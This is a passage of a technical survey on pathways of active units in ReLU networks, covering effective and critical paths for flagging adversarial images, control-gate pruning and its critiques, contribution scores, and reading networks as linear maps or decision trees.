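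### Effective paths

Comparing gates gives every active unit the same importance, whether it contributes a lot to the prediction or almost nothing. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, kept only the units and connections that contribute most. They borrowed the idea from compilers, which record the sequences of instructions that a program runs most often. Their "effective path" is a whole set of units and connections, so it is a pathway rather than a single path. The procedure works backwards from the output:

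1. Start with the output unit of the predicted class.
2. Multiply each value that the unit receives by its weight, and rank the products from largest to smallest.
3. Keep the fewest products that together reach a share θ of the unit's value. The connections behind them, and the units they come from, join the pathway.
4. Do the same for every unit that has just joined, and continue back to the input.

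In the example network, take θ = 0.5. For a = (2, 1), the output is 3, so the chosen products have to reach 1.5. The unit v1 contributes 4, which is enough by itself. Its value is 2, of which u1 supplies 2, and u1 gets its value from x1, so the pathway is x1 → u1 → v1 → y. For b = (1, 2), v1 supplies the whole output of 6. Its value is 3, and u2 supplies 2 of that, which is more than half, so the pathway is x2 → u2 → v1 → y.

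The two pathways share one connection out of five, a Jaccard similarity of 0.2, even though b's active subnetwork lies inside a's. The result depends strongly on θ. At θ = 0.9, b's pathway also includes u1, a's pathway stays the same, and the similarity rises to 0.6. The procedure also ignores units that lower the output, such as v2, which subtracts 1 from the output for a.

Qiu and colleagues defined a class's pathway as all the connections that appear in the pathway of at least one correctly classified training image of that class. At θ = 0.5, the combined pathways of the entire training set covered 14% of the connections in LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, and up to 42% in the larger networks.

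In LeNet, the average similarity between two digits' pathways was about 0.5. For pathways of equal size, this means each shares two thirds of its connections with the other, although Qiu and colleagues describe the pathways as half common and half distinctive. The digit 1 was the most distinctive, with an average similarity of about 0.35 to the other digits, while 5 and 8 had the highest, at 0.6. Qiu and colleagues attribute both results to the digits' shapes. On CIFAR-100, classes from the same broad group, such as flowers, had more similar pathways than classes from different groups.

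Shape is a plausible explanation, but it means that the overlap may reflect how alike the images look and not how the network has organized its work. Measurements during the training of a ResNet are also mixed. After an early rise in similarity, the classes came to share fewer weights, while the share of connections they had in common stayed about the same for a time. (In a convolutional network, one weight serves many connections.)

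Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, measured the overlap in more networks, using units instead of connections:

| Network | Dataset | Average similarity between class pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | ImageNet | 28.8% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 36.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 37.6% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 41.5% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 61.2% |

The AlexNet figure comes from ten randomly chosen classes, but even the most similar pair among all 1,000 ImageNet classes reached only 44%. Gan and colleagues attribute the higher figure for CIFAR-10 to its classes, several of which are animals or vehicles that resemble one another more than ten random ImageNet classes do.

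It is hard to tell whether 36% is low without a baseline, and a useful one would be the overlap between two pathways built from separate halves of the same class. If that overlap were 90%, the classes would be clearly distinct, but if it were 45%, most of the difference between classes would come from variation between individual images.

### Flagging manipulated images

An adversarial image is an image altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network misclassify it. If the network labels an altered photograph of a dog "cat", the photograph's pathway may still differ from those of real cat photographs. Qiu and colleagues tested this by measuring what share of an image's pathway lies inside the pathway of its predicted class. For LeNet, the share was almost always 1 for normal digits and mostly below 1 for adversarial ones.

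For larger networks, the detector measures the overlap between an image's pathway and its predicted class's pathway layer by layer. It also traces a pathway for the image from the network's second-ranked class and compares it with that class's pathway, because the second-ranked class for an adversarial image is often the original class. Adversarial images had less overlap than normal ones for the top-ranked class and more for the second-ranked class. The detector computes a weighted sum of these overlaps, with weights fitted on a tenth of the adversarial examples.

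Qiu and colleagues report the results as an AUC, which is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector scored 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet and, for most attacks, about 0.85 on AlexNet and about 0.88 on ResNet-50. It also worked on attacks missing from its training examples. They say that most competing defences reported similar accuracy, and they see their advantage mainly in the range of attacks and the size of the networks they covered.

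Gan and colleagues' detector, Ptolemy, replaces the weighted sum with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Its average score on AlexNet was 0.94 with θ = 0.5. The score was lower at θ = 0.1 (0.86), because the pathways left out too many relevant units, and at θ = 0.9 (0.91), because the class pathways started to merge.

Tracing a pathway is slow. In AlexNet it took about 12 times as long as classification, even on hardware designed for the purpose. Gan and colleagues therefore built a faster version that marks the units with large outputs in each layer as the network computes them, instead of tracing back from the prediction. On AlexNet this added 2% to the running time, and the detector scored 0.03 lower than Qiu and colleagues' method. On ResNet-18 it scored within 0.01 of that method. The detector can therefore get most of the signal from a list of strongly active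 units, without working out which of them led to the prediction.

### Attackers who know the detector

Qiu and colleagues tested with adversarial images from standard attacks, which are designed to fool the classifier but not to evade a detector. A defence can do well on such tests and still be easy to evade. They mention an earlier detector, MagNet, that others had defeated with slightly larger changes to the images.

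Gan and colleagues attacked their own detector, assuming that the attacker knows both the network and the detection method. The attacker tries to give the altered image the same pathway as a normal image from another class. Choosing units by rank or threshold has no useful gradient, so the attacker cannot optimize the pathway directly. The attacker instead adjusts the pixels to bring the activations as close as possible to those of a normal image from the other class, since identical activations would give identical pathways. Gan and colleagues tried five target images for each input and used the closest match.

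The more layers the attack was designed to match, the less accurate the detector became. When the attack matched only the first three of AlexNet's eight layers, its images were easier to detect than those from standard attacks. They were harder to detect when it matched all eight, though the detector did not fail completely. The changes to the images stayed small.

This attack tries to reproduce a single image's activations, which is more than evading Ptolemy requires. Ptolemy measures only how much of an image's pathway falls inside the class pathway, which combines the pathways of many images. An attacker could therefore score well by combining parts of several images' pathways. Gan and colleagues leave better search methods to future work. Their test rules out one obvious way of defeating the detector, but a more direct attack could do considerably better.

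### Activation values along single paths

In *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) broadened the task to include random noise and images from unfamiliar datasets. Their "critical path" has exactly one unit per layer, or one channel in a convolutional layer. They record the activation values along the path, not just which units are on. For each class, a statistical model draws a boundary around the values that normal training images produce, and the detector flags anything outside it.

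The search for a path starts with a random path and changes one unit at a time, keeping a change if it helps the detector catch more of a set of known anomalies. The final detector combines 21 such paths per class. It did best in every test with pictures from another dataset. For example, with a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 90.7% of house-number pictures, compared with 87.8% for the best competing method.

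The tests on adversarial images are more informative because Zhao and colleagues varied the known anomalies used in the search. One version included examples of all five attacks, and the other included only FGSM, a simple attack that changes the image in one step. The table gives AUC scores for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The third column is for a hybrid method that picks units at random from the effective paths but records their activation values.

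| Attack | Effective paths, overlap | Effective paths, activation values | Critical paths, search saw FGSM only | Critical paths, search saw all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| JSMA | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| C&W | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| DeepFool | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Replacing overlap with activation values greatly improved detection of the first two attacks but slightly worsened detection of the last two. The magnitudes therefore contain information about some manipulations that the choice of units does not.

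The search for critical paths helped little unless it had examples of the attack being tested, which a defender usually would not have in advance. When the search had only FGSM examples, the chosen paths did about as well as units picked at random from the effective paths, and against C&W and DeepFool they did slightly worse than plain overlap.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Shared gates can also help identify which training examples a prediction depends on. By the fixed-gate theorem, examples that share many active paths with a new input should tend to influence its prediction more.

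Kim, Mitchell and Wang use a related idea in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (February 2026). Suppose a network predicts that someone will have a low income, and some labels in its training data reflect prejudice. They look for a small set of training labels that, if changed, would change this person's prediction. They then change those labels and retrain the network. If the prediction changes, this shows that it depended on those labels.

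Trying every combination of labels is impossible for all but the smallest datasets, so the order of the search matters. Kim and colleagues rank the training examples by two scores and average them. One is the Hamming similarity between the example's gates and the person's, with each layer weighted half as much as the next one toward the output. The other comes from a linear regression formula for the effect of each training label on a prediction.

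The theorem uses the neural path kernel instead of Hamming similarity. The two can rank examples differently, as they do with a and (−1, 1) when the new input is b.

The table shows the number of people for whom each method found a set of labels whose change altered the prediction. On the first three datasets, the search could change only one label, and Kim and colleagues tried every possible change to find the true number of solutions. On the other four, the search could change up to 0.1% of the labels.

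| Dataset | People tested | Solutions that exist | Gates and regression | Random choice | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Student | 121 | 24 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| German | 182 | 38 | 38 | 17 | 15 |
| Compas | 200 | unknown | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| Default | 200 | unknown | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Bank | 200 | unknown | 24 | 9 | 11 |
| Adult | 200 | unknown | 44 | 15 | 15 |

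Across the four larger datasets, the combined ranking succeeded for 113 people in total, while choosing labels at random and choosing the nearest examples by Euclidean distance each succeeded for 39. Since distance did no better than chance, the combined ranking must capture something about which examples matter besides how close the inputs are.

The table doesn't show how much of that comes from the gates. The regression score uses only the input data and would be the same for any network. Kim and colleagues report that the two scores together worked better than either alone, which suggests that the gates contribute.

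Influence functions, the usual tools for this job, estimate the effect of each training example from the curvature of the network's error. On the Student dataset, the fastest of four versions took almost an hour per person and the slowest about 70 hours. Ranking by gates and regression took less than a tenth of a second, not counting the retraining. Kim and colleagues left influence functions out of the table because they were so slow, so it is unclear whether influence functions would have found better labels.

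## Finding the few units that matter for one prediction

A photograph can activate thousands of a network's units, many of which barely affect the prediction. Researchers have therefore searched the active subnetwork for a pathway, a much smaller set of units that accounts for the output. Qiu and colleagues' effective paths are one version of such a pathway. Other methods score each unit by its contribution or learn which units to remove.

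Picking the most active units is simple but can mislead. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe a photograph labelled "Shetland sheepdog" for which the most active unit in a ResNet-101 responded to balls and the second most active to dogs' heads. Detecting a ball does little to identify a dog's breed, so they chose units by combining activations with gradients.

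### Learning which channels to remove

In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, proposed learning the selection separately for each image. They work with channels, the groups of units in a convolutional layer that apply the same weights at different positions. Each channel gets a control gate λ, a number that multiplies its output. A control gate of 0 removes the channel and a control gate of 1 leaves it unchanged. For an image x, the method looks for the control gates that minimize:

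L(f(x), f(x; λ)) + γ · Σ λ, with every λ ≥ 0

Here f(x) is the original network's class probabilities, and f(x; λ) is the class probabilities of the network with control gates. L is the cross-entropy, which grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. The second term is a penalty that pushes control gates towards zero, with γ set to 0.05.

All control gates start at 1, and 30 steps of gradient descent adjust them. Among the values that leave the top class unchanged, the method keeps those with the lowest loss. If there are none, it resets all control gates to 1. The method doesn't use the correct label, so it can also select a pathway for a wrong prediction.

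Wang and colleagues applied the method to three networks trained on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

| Network | Channels kept | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.4% | 78.7% | 77.2% |
| VGG-16 | 13.5% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |

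On VGG-16 the method removed about 87% of the channels without changing the top prediction. Repeatedly removing the least active channels eliminated only about 11% before the prediction changed. The comparison favours the control gates, though, because Wang and colleagues let them rise as high as 10 so that the remaining channels can make up for the missing ones. The sparse network may therefore contain signals stronger than any the image produced in the original network.

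They also removed selected channels from the full network. Removing the top 1% of each image's pathway, or about five channels, lowered VGG-16's top-1 accuracy by 34 points, from 71%. Removing five random channels would be unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so the highest control gates do mark channels that the original network relies on. The evidence for the rest of the pathway is weaker. Removing the whole pathway brought accuracy close to zero, but removing an equal number of other channels might also lower it severely.

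The control gates also reflected the content of the images. When people compared groupings of images from the same class, 52% found the groups based on control gates more consistent, while 22% said the same of groups based on a late layer's activations.

### Units that pruning switches on

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues challenged the idea behind this method in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021). The idea, which they call the pruning objective, is to find the smallest group of units that gives the same response as the whole network. They object that removing an active unit changes the inputs to later units and can switch on a unit that was off for the image. The pruned network may then reach the same output through units that the original network did not use.

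A network with four hidden units and no biases shows how:

- First layer: p1 = x1, p2 = x2
- Second layer: q1 = p1, q2 = p2 − p1
- Output: y = q1 + 3 · q2

For the input (3, 1), q2 has a pre-activation of 1 − 3 = −2 and is off. The output of 3 comes entirely from x1, through p1 and q1. If we remove p1 and q1, the −3 term disappears from q2's pre-activation, which becomes 1. The output is then 3 · 1 = 3, the same as before.

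| Units kept | Output | Gradient with respect to (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | (1, 0) |
| p1 and q1 | 3 | (1, 0) |
| p2 and q2 | 3 | (0, 3) |

Both two-unit pathways satisfy the pruning objective perfectly. But the one through p2 and q2 makes the output depend only on x2, even though a small change in x2 has no effect on the original network's output.

Khakzar and colleagues built an algorithm to find such solutions in large networks and so show that they exist there too. It scores each unit by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. It then removes the unit with the lowest score above zero, recalculates the scores and repeats. Units that are off score zero, so the algorithm doesn't remove them while they are off, but some switch on as it removes active units. In the four-unit network, p2 and q2 start with a score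 of zero, so the algorithm has to remove p1 or q1 first. If it removes p1, q2 switches on.

They compared this greedy algorithm with Wang and colleagues' method on VGG-16, using 1,000 ImageNet images and pathways that kept 10% of the units:

| Method | Selected units that were originally off |
|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm, designed to fail | about 69% |
| Control gates starting at 1 | about 8% |
| Units ranked by contribution | 0%, by construction |

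The 69% result proves that the pruning objective allows very misleading pathways, but it does not measure how often an ordinary method finds them. The 8% figure is fairer to Wang and colleagues' method. If half of a network's units are inactive for an image, a random selection would contain about 50% inactive units rather than 8%, so control gates that start at 1 mostly stay within the original active subnetwork.

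When the control gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways drifted further from the originally active units. The four-unit network suggests why. If every control gate starts at 1, the optimization starts from the original network, where q2 is off. But if p1 starts with a control gate of 0.2 and p2 with 0.9, q2 receives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and is on before the first step, so the optimization can use it to restore the output. This happens for one in six random starts. Khakzar and colleagues attribute the meaningful pathways that the method found to Wang and colleagues' choice to start every gate at 1.

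They also generated images that maximize the output of a pathway selected for a picture of figs. With 2% of the units left, contribution-based pathways produced recognizable figs. Most pruned pathways produced something like noise. The exception was again pruning with control gates that started at 1.

### Scoring units by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues' alternative is to score every unit in the original network and keep the highest scorers. The most direct score is the marginal contribution, which is the change in the output when a unit's value becomes zero. Measuring it exactly takes one run of the network per unit, so they approximate it from a single backward pass:

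contribution of a unit ≈ |activation · gradient of the output with respect to that activation|

This version, called NeuronMCT, uses the same score as the greedy algorithm but calculates it only once, before anything has changed. In a ReLU network without biases, the product inside the bars is the sum of the contributions of all active paths through the unit.

The other version, NeuronIntGrad, applies integrated gradients to a layer's activations instead of pixels. It scales the activations up from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient over 50 steps. A layer's scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its output with that layer set to zero. Both versions give a score of zero to any unit that is off.

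Integrated gradients approximate the Shapley value, a unit's average marginal contribution over all combinations of the other units in its layer. Khakzar and colleagues prove that a unit that is off has a Shapley value of zero, because adding its zero output to any combination changes nothing. This result depends on combining units only within one layer. In the four-unit network, q2 is off because of p1, a unit in the previous layer, and the proof does not cover what q2 would do if p1 were removed.

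For the same input, (3, 1), the definitions disagree about the first layer:

| Score | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact marginal contribution | 0 | 0 |
| NeuronMCT | 3 | 0 |
| NeuronIntGrad | 3 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Removing p1 leaves the output at 3 because q2 produces it instead, so p1's exact marginal contribution is zero. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between the two units because either can produce the output alone. The two approximations use the original gates, whereas exact removal lets the gates change, so the approximations give all the credit to p1. This correctly explains how the original network reached its output, which the exact values don't do in this case.

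### The pathway gradient

After selecting a pathway, Khakzar and colleagues freeze every other unit at its value for the image. Frozen units still pass their values forward, so all pre-activations and gates stay the same, but no gradient flows back through them. They use the gradient through the remaining units, which they call the pathway gradient, as the attribution map.

In terms of paths, the pathway gradient is the sum of the weights of the active paths that run entirely through selected units. For the input a = (2, 1) in the example network from earlier sections, NeuronMCT gives these scores:

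| Unit | u1 | u2 | u3 | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The full gradient is (−2, 7). Keeping the three highest-scoring units, u2, u3 and v1, gives (−2, 4), and keeping only u2 and v1 gives (0, 2). The fraction of paths kept shrinks much faster than the fraction of units kept. If a pathway keeps a tenth of the active units in each of three layers, it keeps only a thousandth of the active paths.

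Freezing also guarantees the same output whichever units we select, so the unchanged output is not evidence that we selected the right ones. Evidence for the pathway has to come from the gradient.

If every unit in the pathway has a positive activation, the frozen network is a single linear function within some ball of positive radius around the input (Proposition 4). Pathways selected by NeuronMCT or NeuronIntGrad meet this condition as long as the lowest selected score is above zero (Proposition 5).

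These propositions add little to the ordinary linearity of ReLU networks. The distance from an input to the nearest place where a gate flips is:

radius = smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over the units whose pre-activation z depends on the input

where ‖∇z‖ is the length of the gradient of z with respect to the input. This radius is already positive in the full network unless some pre-activation is exactly zero, which is rare. A unit with a negative pre-activation doesn't prevent local linearity either, since it stays off for small changes. The propositions rule out the exceptional case of an exact zero, but they give no minimum size for the region.

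Freezing can enlarge the region. At a, the full network's nearest boundary is 0.28 away, where v2 switches off. With u1 and v2 frozen, the nearest boundary is 0.71 away. But freezing is not guaranteed to enlarge the region, because it can also move boundaries closer. Here v1's boundary moves from 1 to 0.89 away because v1's pre-activation now depends differently on the input. The attribution map uses the gradient at the image itself, where the full network's gradient is also well defined. If the pathway gradient gives a better map, it must be because of the paths it leaves out.

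### Three tests of the maps

People tend to prefer maps that outline the object, but the network may have based its prediction on something else. Khakzar and colleagues therefore relied on three tests that need no human judgement.

The parameter-randomization test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the last to the first, and compares each new attribution map with the original. A map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, which alters the backward signal at each ReLU, produces clear pictures but fails this test. The pathway gradient passed it on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

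Input degradation removes the pixels with the lowest scores first and measures how much the output changes. If a map correctly gives low scores to pixels that don't matter, the output should stay nearly the same. Khakzar and colleagues ran this test on the original network, not the frozen one, so it applies to the network they wanted to explain.

Removing pixels may also change a network's output just because the network was never trained on such damaged images. The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) addresses this by removing the highest-scoring pixels from the dataset and training a new network on the result. If accuracy barely falls, the removed pixels were not essential to the task. As Srinivas and Fleuret noted, retraining can make a network rely on other parts of the image, so the test measures information in the data as well as what the original network used. ROAR took more than 100 training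 runs, which ruled out ImageNet.

An appendix to *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) summarizes each result as the area under a curve. Lower values are better in every column. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs.

| Method | Degradation, CIFAR-10 | Degradation, Birdsnap | Degradation, ImageNet | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
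| Gradient | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Gradient times input | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| GradCAM | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| NeuronIntGrad, smoothed | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

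The pathway gradient did far better than methods that score pixels directly. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that this is because a unit responds to a group of related pixels, whereas removing a single pixel from an object has little effect. But GradCAM, which combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into a coarse heat map, did about as well without selecting a pathway. The pathway gradient gives much finer detail, which is an advantage if that detail is accurate.

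Khakzar and colleagues take the results as confirmation that their pathways correspond to critical features of the input. However, smoothing the maps improved the scores further, and they think smoothness also helps GradCAM in ROAR. Some of the improvement over the plain gradient could therefore come from smoothness. A more direct test would compute the pathway gradient for the same number of randomly chosen active units. If those maps scored as well, the ranking of units would not be responsible for the improvement.

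### The same output from fewer units

When a pruned network gives the same output as the original, the remaining units are sufficient to produce it without the others. In the four-unit network, p2 and q2 are sufficient in this sense, even though they contributed nothing to the original output. We can't tell from this result whether the remaining units would still produce the output with the others present.

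In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in a language model with 67 million parameters. The model uses attention and a smooth activation function, so the path sum doesn't apply, but the question is the same. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple parts and looked for the ones that mattered for one prediction. Given "The princess lost", the full model assigned a probability of 0.586 to "her". With only six of the parts, the model assigned it 0.895.

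Bushnaq and colleagues then let an adversary restore the removed parts, each at any strength from none to full, in whatever combination hurt the prediction most. The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six parts were enough to produce the word, but not to suppress other computations that favoured different words. When they selected the parts under this kind of attack from the start, they needed 150, and an adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

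The same test distinguishes the two pathways in the four-unit network. If we keep p1 and q1, the output stays at 3 no matter how strongly we restore p2 and q2. If we keep p2 and q2, restoring p1 to a third of its strength lowers the pre-activation of q2 to 1 − 1 = 0, and the output falls from 3 to 0.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect the problem to affect much of the research on finding subnetworks by masking. Wang and colleagues' control gates find subnetworks this way, though nobody seems to have run this test on them. How much robustness to require is an open question, because a strong enough adversary can combine many tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that requiring complete robustness could rule out explanations that are good for practical purposes.

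Khakzar and colleagues' objection also has a more general form. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that an intervention can activate "hidden pathways" that no natural input would. Such an intervention may leave the output looking normal in one context but change it in another. The paper recommends repeating interventions in different contexts and reporting how far the internal values depart from natural ones.

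The usual test of a selection fixes every other part of the model at its average output and checks whether the behaviour survives. The selection is more convincing if removing it also destroys the behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses both tests, but reports that its circuits are still not fully faithful to the model.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, ran both checks on a ResNet-50. They scored channels with integrated gradients, much as NeuronIntGrad does, and grouped those that tended to contribute together. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and largely spared the others. Keeping only the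 selected channels left a network that could recognize black widows and little else. Groups based on contributions needed fewer channels for this than groups based on activations. Because the groups come from 50,000 images, the result is better evidence that contribution scores identify the channels that matter for a class than that they explain a single prediction.

Contribution scores also have a weakness, because positive and negative path contributions can cancel within a unit's score. For a in the example network, v2 has the lowest score, 1, and would be removed first, even though its four non-zero paths contribute −2, −2, 2 and 1, whose absolute values add up to 7.

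*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of cancellation in a trained digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units. One first-layer unit was active for images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the output for "3", because its positive and negative paths nearly cancelled. Those paths were about as strong as in cases where the unit had a large effect. Ranking units by net contribution would place this unit alongside units whose paths are all weak.

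Liu and colleagues therefore score whole paths, averaging along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, as integrated gradients do. In a ReLU network with an all-zero reference, a path's score is its usual contribution multiplied by the share of the line on which the path is active. Their search finds the strongest paths by computing an upper limit on the scores in each group of paths and exploring the most promising group first. On a laptop, it handled a network with about 10²⁸ paths.

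## Explaining a prediction with the linear model of chosen paths

The simplest explanation based on active paths uses all of them and presents the coefficients of the local linear map like those of an ordinary regression model. This explanation is exact, but a trained network can have thousands of local linear maps, and each one combines paths that support the prediction with paths that count against it. Researchers have merged maps to reduce their number and left out paths to avoid this mixing, but either change makes the explanation inexact.

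### Reading off the whole linear map

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, call this approach unwrapping. They pass the training data through a network, record every activation pattern that occurs and compute the linear map for each one. They tried it on four small datasets, with networks of at most 160 hidden units. The simplest dataset, a noisy one-dimensional wave, produced 64 linear maps. The other three produced more:

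| Dataset | Examples | Features | Linear maps | Regions with a single example or class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCircles (two rings of points) | 2,000 | 2 | 530 | 84.9% |
| BostonHouse (house prices) | 506 | 13 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FicoHeloc (credit risk) | 9,871 | 35 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

The FicoHeloc training set had about 7,900 examples, so there was almost one map per example. Sudjianto and colleagues attribute such tiny regions to networks having more parameters than they need. They consider the coefficients interpretable only in regions with enough examples.

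To remedy this, they merge neighbouring regions with similar coefficients, absorb the small ones into larger ones and fit a new linear model to each merged region. On FicoHeloc this left an average of 1.55 models over 100 runs, which had a slightly higher test AUC than the network (0.805 against 0.800). One logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, was enough for this dataset, which someone reading the 7,423 exact maps one at a time could easily have missed.

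Sudjianto and colleagues also applied the method to home loans, using a network with two hidden layers of five units to predict default from 55 variables. Merging the network's 62 regions into three raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. In the largest region, with 85% of the loans, the most important variables were the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. In the riskiest region, the most important variable was whether payments were already overdue. A lender can easily check these summaries against experience. However, the merged models were fit to actual loan outcomes, not to the network's predictions, so a merged model can predict default well without showing how the network predicts it.

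*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) extends the algebra to networks that process graphs and multi-dimensional arrays. It also uses the linear maps to compute SHAP values, which are Shapley values for input features. Reference values replace the features left out of a combination. If all the combinations stay in one linear region, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its actual value and its reference value.

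Villani and McBurney acknowledge that replacing a feature will usually move the input into another region. Their general formula then needs the linear map for every combination of replaced features, and 35 features have about 34 billion combinations. Running the network on each combination would give the same answer, so knowing the maps saves little computation. The abstract mentions experiments on graph networks, but the paper reports only proofs.

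### A decision tree or a few regimes

Researchers are still developing unwrapping. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) compute the exact map for each input and also look for dominant units to target when simplifying the network. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) use a method called RENTT to convert the whole network into an equivalent decision tree.

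Each level of the tree tests whether one hidden unit is on, and each leaf holds the linear map for the resulting pattern. The tree for the example network from earlier sections would have five levels, and the test for v2 would depend on the branch. That test is 2x1 − 3x2 > 0 when u1, u2 and u3 are all on, but x1 − 2x2 > 0 when u3 is off. The tree therefore contains the conditions that open and close each gate, which a list of active paths leaves out.

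A full tree for n ReLU units has 2ⁿ leaves, so RENTT builds only the branches that training examples reach. In tests on three small classification datasets, its running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units raised to a power between 1.3 and 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier algorithm. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that building the tree for a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes but need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. They concede that image networks may still be too large for RENTT.

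Every test in the tree can involve all the input features, which makes the tree hard to read. Monke and colleagues therefore summarize it with two scores for each feature: its coefficient, and the coefficient times the feature's value. The second score is again gradient times input. They compared these scores with those of established methods on two simple functions and seven tabular datasets, such as Iris flowers and California house prices. Networks with only 12 hidden units were enough for all but one of the tabular datasets.

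One of the functions was y = 4x1 + x2 + 0.001x3. RENTT recovered the coefficient of 4 for x1, whereas a method called SAGE gave x1 a score of 0.054. SAGE measures how much a feature improves the predictions, so its score need not equal the slope. Monke and colleagues call their own scores the ground truth, but they note that "importance" has several meanings and that such comparisons may favour the meaning a researcher prefers.

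REALM gives up exactness to get fewer models. Cheng and colleagues first train a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original. They then group the student's activation patterns into regimes and fit a linear model to each regime. Another linear model, the explanatory gate, shows which features assign an input to its regime. They tested REALM on three tabular datasets and three image datasets. The tabular results were:

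| Dataset | Measure | Original network | Student | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | Error (lower is better) | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 |
| California Housing | Error (lower is better) | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 |
| Covertype (forest types) | AUC (higher is better) | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 |

The student nearly matches the original, so most of the performance loss comes from replacing the student's many linear maps with fewer. The reduced model still used 150 regimes for the eight features of California Housing, and on that dataset the explanatory gate predicted an input's regime poorly (AUC 0.74).

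The image datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of flowers. REALM came close to the original network on MNIST, and some regimes grouped digits by writing style, such as slanted and upright 1s. But for images the linear models use features learned by the student's convolutional layers, so a coefficient is only as clear as the feature it belongs to. The regimes also belong to the student, which may divide the inputs differently from the original network.

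### Evidence for and against the same class

Lim and colleagues object to unwrapping even for a single prediction. They use a network with two inputs, in which ReLU acts on h1, h2 and k:

- First layer: h1 = −x1 + x2, h2 = x1 + x2 − 4
- Second layer: k = h1 − h2 + 2
- Output: y = k − 1

The network predicts the positive class when y > 0. For the input (1, 4), h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and k = 3 − 1 + 2 = 4, so all three units are on and y = 3. The output splits into three parts:

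| Part | Formula | Value at (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Through h1 and k | −x1 + x2 | 3 |
| Through h2 and k | −x1 − x2 + 4 | −1 |
| Biases of k and y | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| Whole output | −2x1 + 5 | 3 |

Unwrapping gives x1 a coefficient of −2 and x2 a coefficient of 0. The 0 is the sum of +1 and −1, so it hides two opposite effects of x2. Lim and colleagues say the sum conveys "mixed messages", because the part through h1 supports the positive class while the part through h2 opposes it. They say the second part predicts the negative class once the biases are added, but their formula gives exactly 0, which is on the boundary between the classes. They would explain the prediction by the first part alone, in which x1 counts against the positive class and x2 counts for it.

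### Selecting units that favour the class

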